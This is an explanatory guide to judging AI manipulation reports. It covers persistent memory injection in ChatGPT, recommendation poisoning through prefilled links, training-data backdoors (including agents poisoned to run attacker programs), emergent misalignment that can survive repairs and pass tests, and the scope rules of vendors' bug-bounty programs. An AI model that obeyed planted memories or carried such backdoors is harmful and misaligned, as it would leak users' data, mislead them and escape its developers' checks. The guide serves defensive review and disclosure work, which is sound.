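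OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider the attack a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that it affected the integrity of a user's stored memories and all future conversations. He also wrote that he would like to understand OpenAI's reasoning.

He had the better argument, because this attack let a stranger add to or erase data in someone else's account, whereas the supplier's misleading summary changed no record. In OpenAI's favour, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice, and the user could open it and remove the entry. That makes the flaw less severe, but the stranger's change was still unauthorised.

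In June Rehberger sent a second report, which added data theft. His follow-up post on Embrace The Red, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, explains that the ChatGPT app for macOS could leak text by loading an image from an attacker's server, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak. OpenAI had added a check against this to the web version in December 2023, but the macOS app shipped without it. A planted memory made the leak permanent, so the attacker received everything the user typed and every reply from then on, including in new conversations.

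OpenAI closed the leak through images in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app. Rehberger pointed out that a website or document could still write false memories, the behaviour he had described in his first report. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) notes that OpenAI had extended memory to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users at the start of September.

Both reports described the same unauthorised write, and OpenAI acted on the one that also demonstrated data exfiltration. Someone who can plant a note will have a stronger case if they also show, on test accounts, what the note makes the assistant do.

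### What has changed since

The weakness affected other products besides ChatGPT. Google and other companies restricted automatic changes to memory after Rehberger's demonstration, according to Techzine, but in February 2025 he planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini as well. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, demonstrated the same weakness in an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for developers.

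OpenAI also assigned ChatGPT's web browsing to a second model that can't read the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, a 2025 advisory from the security company Tenable, describes how Tenable still planted memories in ChatGPT through text in the comment sections of ordinary sites. OpenAI hadn't patched the flaw when Tenable published the advisory.

A later case went differently. OpenAI had limited the use of memory together with connected apps, such as Gmail, in the same chat. *ZombieAgent*, by Radware, another security company, describes a way round these limits that let a shared file plant lasting instructions and leak data. Radware reported it on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Like Rehberger's second report, this one included data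 theft, so we can't infer from it how OpenAI would now treat a false memory that leaks nothing.

ChatGPT's memory has become harder to inspect. The 2024 version kept a list of separate notes, mostly ones the user had asked for. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that draws on many conversations and continually revises what ChatGPT remembers, without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the source material can include past chats, files and connected email. Users see a summary, but it may omit details, and the "Sources" list under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply.

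A reporter can no longer count on a single suspicious entry with a notice beside it. These steps help:

- **Record before deleting.** OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so a late report could arrive after the evidence has gone.
- **Save the "Sources" list separately.** ChatGPT leaves it out when a user shares a conversation by link.
- **Repeat the question without memory.** A temporary chat in "Unpersonalized" mode doesn't use existing memories. If the odd answer appears there too, memory probably didn't cause it.
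- **Look for the original material.** Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, file or email in place.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The attackers so far have been researchers simulating theft. Microsoft (2026) described in February how ordinary businesses do something similar to promote themselves, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". When a visitor clicks a website's "Summarize with AI" button, it opens their assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

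Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real companies, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts tried to save whole paragraphs of advertising copy to the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that add buttons with such links to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to grow a company's presence in AI memory.

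These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants saved the notes or how many users then received biased advice. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. The delivery method worked in at least one major product, though. Tenable's 2025 advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, found that ChatGPT's website submitted prefilled prompts as soon as the user followed the link, without asking for confirmation, and rated this flaw high.

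### When is it an attack, and when is it marketing?

A hotel does nothing wrong by writing a flattering description of itself, even if an assistant repeats it. Four questions help to distinguish such ordinary promotion from manipulation. Who is allowed to write to the place where the text ended up? Did anyone hide an instruction from the user? Does the effect outlast the session? Does it affect people other than the one who caused it? The table applies these questions to a hotel and a travel company.

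| Case | Who controls the place | Hidden from the user? | Outlasts the session? | Affects others? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel praises itself on its own site | The hotel | No | Only while the page is up | Yes | Marketing |
| Invisible text on that site orders assistants to rank the hotel first | The hotel | Yes | Only while the page is up | Yes | Prompt injection |
| The hotel's summary button saves it as a preferred hotel | The user | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Memory manipulation |
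| An outsider slips a false refund rule into the travel company's help pages | The travel company | Not necessarily | Until someone removes it | Yes | Retrieval poisoning |
| A guest tells her own assistant to prefer the hotel | The user | No | Yes | No | Ordinary use |

Who controls the place where the text appears matters most in recognising manipulation. The notes in Maria's assistant belong to her, and a hotel has no more right to edit them than to edit her address book. The hotel may publish on its own site, but the text there becomes manipulation if it gives orders to someone else's assistant rather than describing the hotel. Whether the text affects other people is a weak test by itself, since honest advertising also affects them.

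Concealment is useful evidence of intent, but an attack doesn't need it. The false refund rule could appear openly on a help page and still mislead every customer who asks. The summary button is only partly hidden, because a careful user could hover over it and read the whole prompt in the link. A user who clicks the button agrees to a summary. A company might argue that she also agreed to the rest of the prompt, but few people would expect a summary to change the advice they get about hotels next spring.

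Microsoft compares the practice to search-engine poisoning and to adware, unwanted software that shows advertisements on a person's computer. Adware is the closer match because, like a planted memory, it stays with the individual user and keeps promoting a brand without their informed consent. Search-engine poisoning distorts a public ranking, which the search company can correct for everyone.

Even if the button is an attack, a bounty program may not pay for a report of it. Google has a category called "context manipulation" that may fit, but under Microsoft's current severity table a biased hotel recommendation could count as a content issue. Reporters can improve their chances by describing the weakness that the assistant's maker can fix, which is that a link can write to a user's memory without the user's approval, rather than the hotel's advertising, which the maker can't stop.

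## Recognising manipulation through training data and fine-tuning access

An attacker's email or memory note stops working once someone deletes it, but deleting a page that a model was trained on does not undo the page's effect on the weights. The developer may have collected that page a year earlier along with billions of others, so the person who notices the odd behaviour will rarely know where it came from.

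### How poisoned data becomes a backdoor

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, as software slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using much smaller sets of chosen material, which teach the model to answer questions, use tools and refuse some requests.

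Data poisoning can happen at either stage. Suppose an invented word appears in some of the training documents, always followed by German text. Training on those documents teaches the model to connect the word with German, and no other document weakens that connection because the word appears nowhere else. The finished model writes English as usual until someone types this trigger word, then switches to German.

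Ordinary tests miss a backdoor like this because they don't contain the trigger. The model could answer ten thousand exam questions and score the same as a clean one.

### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that larger models are harder to poison. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to write more poisoned text to reach the same percentage. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

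The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They repeated every combination three times and added some runs with larger or smaller amounts of clean text, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish after seeing the trigger and write normally otherwise.

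Gibberish is easy to measure because it is hard to predict. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. The researchers gave every model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

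Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant even though the percentage fell more than twentyfold.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

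The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says in its summary of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safeguards. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated scheme for stealing data.

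### From gibberish to harmful actions

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour and followed it through the whole training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker on the user's machine.

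The attack survived, and when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's own request, it worked on 92.7% of test requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare trigger that an attacker would have to plant in material the agent reads worked on only 10.5% of requests, even for the largest model. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

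General ability gave no warning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%.

This study used far more poisoned documents than the earlier one, though, because 0.1% of its data came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% in the matching run with the full number. Even 2,500 was ten times the number that had reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The two experiments differ in several ways, and the 1.4% figure comes from a single run, but reviewers have good reason to question a report that cites "250 documents" as proof that anyone can plant a data-stealing backdoor. A rate of 1.4% would still matter in a product with millions of users.

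### Getting text into a training set

Both teams put the poison into the data themselves. An outsider has to get it there through the open web.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that poisoning training data was practical. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired domains, the method NIST describes. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, according to Souly and colleagues.

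Web comments are a less obvious route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach a training set. They multiplied three probabilities: that a page has a comment section, that the software extracting the page's text keeps the comment, and that the page then passes the filters developers use to remove poor material. The result was

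0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to try nearly 200,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, so they couldn't measure how many moderators would delete. Advertisements didn't work because the extraction software doesn't collect their content.

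They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments favouring one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu's experiments, but this result shows that the pattern is not general. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary training text also contains opinions about well-known companies, whereas almost nothing in clean data contradicts a trigger.

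Some opponents of generative AI already try openly to poison training data. They run services that feed crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, endless generated text or code containing deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training, and one page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. In code from one service, they found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training code, close to the 95.0% for genuine source code. The filter checks a document's form, not whether its content is correct. A page's presence in an archive doesn't establish that any model learned from it, and these pages are meant to waste crawlers' time or degrade models in general, not to plant a trigger.

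### Looking for a backdoor without the trigger

A reviewer may suspect that a model has a backdoor without knowing what sets it off. In February Microsoft (2026) described a scanner that looks for three signs:

- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the input.
- Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and researchers can get them to repeat fragments, sometimes including the trigger.
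- Part of a trigger, or a garbled version, is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how well they match these signs. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code.

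Another method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), recovered phrases close in meaning to the trigger of a known backdoored model, though none of them activated the backdoor. Such a result is a lead, but it does not yet demonstrate that a model has a backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. A statistic computed from the weights ranked part of the trigger first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Both underlying models were small, at roughly 360 million parameters, and the method was less reliable on versions trained to defeat it.

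These detection methods are hard to compare when each team tests them on its own backdoors. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a shared collection of about 800 backdoored models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and scores each method on whether it recovers the trigger. Some of these models also had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak in general. Ordinary tests may therefore detect a side effect even when they miss the backdoor, but a normal score is not evidence that a model is clean.

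Scanners like Microsoft's need access to the model's weights. If the provider keeps the model on its own servers, an outside reporter can't run a scanner and must supply either the trigger or evidence about the training data.

### What fine-tuning access allows

A law firm using a provider's fine-tuning service might upload a few thousand examples of questions answered in its house style. The provider trains a copy of its model on them and gives the firm a private model name to use in its requests. Often the provider leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which it applies only to that firm's requests.

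Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues (2023) reported that fine-tuning on a small number of examples could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and that even harmless examples could weaken refusals somewhat. Microsoft (2026) reported that a technique normally used to improve a model's safety behaviour can also remove it. Providers can screen customers' data and test the resulting models, but these checks don't catch everything.

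A customer who weakens a model's refusals this way usually does so on purpose. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the training data did not cover, which makes it harder to work out from a model's answers what somebody taught it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended violence or said humans should be enslaved or wiped out. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task had produced harmful behaviour well outside it.

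How often it happened depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the well-known 20% rate comes from eight questions the original team selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The control groups made the finding persuasive. A model trained on secure code gave no such answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues also kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer-security class, and the effect largely disappeared. The code was equally bad in both cases, which suggests that the model had learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

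In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. They also compared activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Further training on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment in the insecure-code model.

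Later researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of twelve open models, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared the original versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models with versions trained on secure and insecure code. Alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four models, which fits the idea that large models are more susceptible.

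The broadest comparison so far doesn't support a simple link with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure of the change is

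Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, meaning the model has moved halfway from its starting rate to the worst possible rate. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. But none of the eight models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the experiment can't rule out the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest.

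Some of these scores may reflect a drop in competence. Ministral, which had the largest change, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability. The standard eight questions can also miss real changes. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on those questions, but Domingues and colleagues still found a rise in discrimination.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to reverse it almost at once, but this was largely a result of differences in answer length, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's quick repair. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common repairs, including later training on good examples, could make a model pass the usual tests while the bad behaviour remained and reappeared in particular contexts.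 The model then acts much like one with a backdoor, although nobody chose a trigger.

Alarming answers from a fine-tuned model are weak evidence of an attack, because a customer may have unintentionally caused them by training on carelessly chosen data. Someone reviewing a report needs to see the training examples and find out who supplied them.

### A private copy or a model that others use?

A customer who fine-tunes a model and then reports that it gives terrible answers may have harmed nobody. The customer chose the data, and the provider trained a separate copy that only the customer can use, leaving the main model unchanged.

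Microsoft rates the severity of poisoning as Critical if the model's output affects other users and Low if it affects only the attacker. Google's 2023 criteria likewise covered backdoors only where the model's output changes a victim's account or data. To tell whether anyone changed the model without authority, a reviewer also has to know who was entitled to choose the training data. Suppose the shoe shop from the previous section fine-tunes its own support bot.

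| What happened | Who supplied the data | Who gets the answers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist trains the refusals out of his own copy | The hobbyist | The hobbyist | Private change, possibly a breach of the provider's terms |
| The shop trains its bot to mislead people about refunds | The shop | Its customers | Dishonest, but not an unauthorised change |
| A contractor hides a trigger in examples it sells to the shop | The contractor | Its customers | Poisoning of the shop's model |
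| The shop retrains every night on chats that anyone can write | Anyone | Its customers | Flaw in the shop's data pipeline |
| One customer's training job changes another customer's model | An unrelated customer | The other customer's users | Serious flaw at the provider |

Whether a model counts as private depends on whose point of view you take. For the provider, the shop's bot is one customer's copy, and poisoning it doesn't affect other customers' models, but for the shop it is a shared system used by thousands of people. A report about the nightly retraining should go to the shop, because the provider can't decide which chats the shop trains on. It should also go to the provider if the provider's own service recommended that set-up.

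The hobbyist's case is harder than it looks because his copy may answer requests that the provider wanted every copy to refuse. He could use those answers to hurt someone, so the provider has good reason to want to know about it. But the harm would come from what he does with the answers, as it would after a jailbreak, not from changing a model that somebody else relies on. If he releases the copy and hides what he did, the people who use it become possible victims.

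Some systems learn from all their users by design, so no user has a private copy. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in an early guide for Microsoft staff who assess machine-learning flaws, give the example of an attacker who submits legitimate antivirus software as malware. If the classifier learns from that submission, it may start blocking the software on other people's computers. The attacker needs no special access, only an ordinary reporting form. A chatbot whose developer trains on users' ratings or conversations could have a similar weakness.

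A reporter can use two unconnected accounts to check whether fine-tuning a copy of a model affects the standard model. She fine-tunes a copy on a harmless made-up fact from one account, then uses the other to ask the standard model about that fact, with web search and memory turned off. If only her copy repeats the fact, the change is private. If the standard model also repeats it, the provider has a serious problem to investigate.

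### Altered weights and infected model files

An intruder who can edit a model's stored weights doesn't need to poison its training data. Microsoft assesses such edits as ordinary tampering, which makes sense because they raise the same questions as other tampering: how the intruder got in, what they could write to, and which systems loaded the altered file.

A downloaded model usually comes with code and other data as well as the weights. An attacker can hide malware in that code or data, so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. Microsoft distinguishes this from poisoning, and normal malware scanners are the first line of defence against it. The reporter doesn't need to show that the model gives strange answers, because it may give good ones while the malware copies the user's files.

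Altered weights contain no program for a malware scanner to find. The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different hash, so the reviewer can compare the suspect file's hash with the one its publisher lists. People often convert models to smaller formats, which also changes the hash, so a mismatch isn't proof of an attack. A match confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it on clean data.

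Developers routinely build on models they didn't train. Marshall and colleagues warned in 2019 that an attacker could poison a model in a public collection and reach everyone who reused it. A report about such a model should identify the exact file and where it came from, because two downloads with the same name may contain different weights.

### What each kind of report can prove

Someone who reports a poisoning risk often has access only to the data pipeline. They may have found that a dataset still points to a domain anyone can buy, or that a company's training folder accepts uploads from strangers. They can prove this without planting any data, by showing the expired registration or the folder's permissions. This is a real weakness that the company can fix before its next training run, but it doesn't establish that any existing model contains a backdoor.

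In the opposite case, a reporter plants text on a website and says the model has now learned it. The quickest check is the date, because a model can't have learned from a page that appeared after its developer stopped collecting data. Far more often, the assistant has looked the page up while answering. If the behaviour disappears when web search is off, the training data probably didn't cause it.

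A reporter who has found a trigger can offer stronger evidence, but needs a control. She should run the same requests with the trigger, without it, and with an unrelated phrase of similar length in its place. The last version rules out the possibility that any strange text confuses the model. Near copies of the trigger are poor controls because backdoors often respond to them too.

Even a reliable trigger might not be a backdoor. The work on adversarial inputs found that some strings of characters make unpoisoned models misbehave, so the best test is to run the same requests on an untouched version of the model. In tests by Hu and colleagues, clean models never produced the harmful command, with or without the trigger, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. Together these results are strong evidence that the poisoning caused the behaviour.

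A fine-tuned model can be compared with the model the customer started from, which the provider usually still has. The comparison should use the same settings and system prompt, and ideally include a copy fine-tuned on harmless examples of the same kind, because fine-tuning alone can weaken a model's safeguards. Manipulation during pretraining is much harder to check, because every released version may have been trained on the same poisoned data, and an older model that behaves normally may differ in many other ways. Hu's team could train matching models on clean data because their models were small, but retraining a leading model from scratch to settle one report is impractical. The developer will usually have to search its stored training data for the trigger and examine the text that follows it.

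## Deciding whether a program's rules cover the behaviour

A reviewer may still have to reject a report after reproducing the manipulation and tracing it to its source, because each company chooses which flaws its program covers. The rules of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI differ in many details but share the test of whether the manipulation affects anyone other than the person who performed it. Anthropic's public program instead distinguishes between the company's code and its models' answers.

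### Who the victim is, and what happens to them

In its 2023 criteria, Google put jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session out of scope. It accepted prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets.

Google accepted reports of backdoors and tampering with training data only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. If someone poisoned a shopping assistant's training data so that it recommended one brand of boots, thousands of customers might get bad advice, but the report would be out of scope unless the assistant also changed their accounts, for example by ordering the boots.

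Google's rules were broader for prompt attacks, and also covered injections into tools whose responses feed into decisions that directly affect victims. If Google made the recruiter's screening tool, the CV with a hidden instruction would probably qualify, because other applicants could lose an interview. A backdoor that favoured the same candidate would qualify only if it changed somebody's account or data. Both attacks harm the other applicants equally, so it is hard to justify the difference by the harm done. The difficulty of proof may be a better justification, since outsiders can rarely show what happened during training.

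The victim can also be the company. Google accepted reports of attacks that stole a confidential model's exact architecture or weights. It also accepted reports of adversarial perturbations if they reliably fooled a security control and an attacker could gain from it. An altered picture that gets past a filter for banned goods might qualify, but one that makes a photo app label a cat as a dog would not.

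Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on users other than the attacker. It also excludes content issues, though Microsoft asks reporters to submit them through the same portal, marked "AI derived harm". The program also excludes attempts to leak the system prompt and cases where the model appears to run code but doesn't, such as when it outputs a made-up list of a server's files.

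OpenAI (2026) built the same test into its Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March. One category covers text from an attacker that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Someone who types such text into their own chat is not a third party, so they would have to show some other kind of harm.

### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* announced a separate program for AI flaws in October 2025. Google's abuse program had previously covered these flaws, and its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the new rules as clearer about scope.

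Press coverage of Google's AI bounty program was confusing about whether prompt injections qualify. SecurityWeek reported that the program excludes them but accepts attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or persistently manipulate the victim's "AI environment". A prompt injection can do all of these. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs, both of them injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. According to heise online's *Google*, the qualifying list also includes injections that are invisible to the victim and change their account.

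These accounts are consistent if the exclusion applies to injections that change only the model's replies. "Prompt injection" names a technique, while Google's categories mostly describe effects. A reporter who writes only "I found a prompt injection in Gemini" has therefore omitted the effect, which determines the category. Describing the same bug as "a stranger's message can unlock the front door" makes the category obvious.

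TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories in Google's program, three of which matter most for manipulation. Rogue actions are changes to a victim's account or data. Data exfiltration means sensitive information leaves without the victim's approval. Context manipulation covers lasting changes to the material a victim's assistant works from, so a planted memory fits best there. Rehberger's first report to OpenAI showed false memories but no theft. A similar report to Google could qualify for the lasting change alone.

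Content issues are still outside the program. Google prefers users to report them in the product, so that the report includes the model, the context and other technical details.

According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports about generative AI products in the first year of its AI bug bounties, and about one in six led a product team to take action. The rate was similar across Google's other bounty programs, so it isn't evidence that AI reports were unusually bad.

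### Flaws with no single bug to repair

Google used to handle AI reports through a program for abuse risks. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define these as product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. Unlike a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself. For example, ordinary users and spammers may both want an assistant that can send email. The developer can't remove that feature without making the product useless, but can limit how many messages an account sends in an hour.

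OpenAI used a similar distinction to exclude many AI flaws from its original bounty. In 2023, TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported the company's argument that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report such issues through a separate form.

The Safety Bug Bounty partly reverses that policy. OpenAI now accepts problems with meaningful abuse or safety risks even if they don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Besides hijacked agents, it lists:

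- agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale;
- other harmful actions by agents, if the reporter can show plausible and material harm;
- model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, and other flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information;
- ways around account restrictions, bans and controls on automation.

If a user can access data or features beyond their permissions, the report belongs in OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty. The teams can move a report from one program to the other, so submitting it through the wrong form shouldn't disqualify it.

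Jailbreaks remain out of scope in the public safety program, though OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms. For flaws outside the list, it may pay case by case if there is a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI's 2023 objection has therefore become an eligibility requirement. A reporter with an unusual finding should propose a specific repair, such as requiring the user's approval before saving a note that came from an email, rather than a general aim such as making the model harder to manipulate.

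A planted memory that leaks nothing would fit the injection category only if OpenAI considered saving it a harmful action. The case for harm is much stronger for a note that Maria has approved all of a supplier's invoices than for one about her favourite colour.

### Which part of the product failed?

Anthropic's public bounty covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. In the policy text of 7 May 2026, Anthropic excludes issues with "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for them. The text doesn't mention prompt injection.

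An injection that gets past a control around the model has a good claim to be in scope, whatever the model wrote. A strict reader could argue that every injection works through the model's response and is therefore out of scope, but under the same policy Anthropic accepts reports of failures in these controls. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, opens a window to ask permission to run a command. Anthropic calls bypasses of this window vulnerabilities and still welcomes reports of them, though it warns that it will probably close many as duplicates because it is already working on a broader repair.

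A prompt injection is less likely to count as a reportable flaw if it uses a permission the user has already granted. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run an edited file. Anthropic considers the user who turned the mode on responsible for this. A report about Claude Code should therefore state which permissions were active and which check failed.

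Microsoft's rules depend on the product and the type of account. The consumer program requires a personal account. A separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version that EchoLeak affected, ran only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only for participants in a live hacking event. That bounty had nearly the same AI exclusions, plus one for agents that a user has built insecurely. If an employee builds an agent with access to payroll data and lets any visitor question it, Microsoft wouldn't treat a resulting leak as its own flaw.

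A new flaw like EchoLeak would now fall outside both bounties. It would still be a vulnerability, and Microsoft says a submission outside one program may earn an award under its Standard Award Policy. A reviewer should record "outside this program" and "not a security flaw" as separate findings, because the first may only mean the report needs to go to another team.

Microsoft's consumer program had an award category for "Model Manipulation" in the narrow sense of attacks during training. Microsoft removed it on 16 September 2025, saying the change aligned the program with its severity classification. The award table still includes "Inference Manipulation", which covers attacks on individual requests. Poisoning isn't on the list of exclusions, and Microsoft reviews submissions case by case, so it's unclear whether a poisoning report could still earn money.

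An outsider can't check whether some of Microsoft's exclusions apply. One covers patterns of vulnerability for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This is reasonable if one fix will resolve dozens of similar vulnerabilities, but a reporter can't know about the investigation before sending the report.

### Which version of the rules applies

A program's rules can change while a report is waiting for review. Anthropic applies the policy that was in force when the reporter disclosed the flaw, so the reviewer should keep a copy of the rules from the day the report arrived.

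The two most recent changes affected the reporting process and the rewards more than the kinds of manipulation that qualify. In October 2026, Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source software program after a sharp rise in automated submissions. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes the pause as temporary. The pause doesn't affect the AI program, but someone who finds a flaw in open-source AI code that Google publishes may need to report it another way.

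In November OpenAI raised its security bounties and promised short campaigns for researchers who test newly launched features. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions no change to the kinds of flaw that qualify.

### How other vendors compare

Most AI products come from companies with much thinner policies than these four. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the broadest survey so far, examined 264 vendors. The researchers chose them from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market-research company, because many firms that advertise AI hardly use it. They looked for each vendor's policy by searching the web, bounty platforms and security.txt files, which websites use to publish a security contact.

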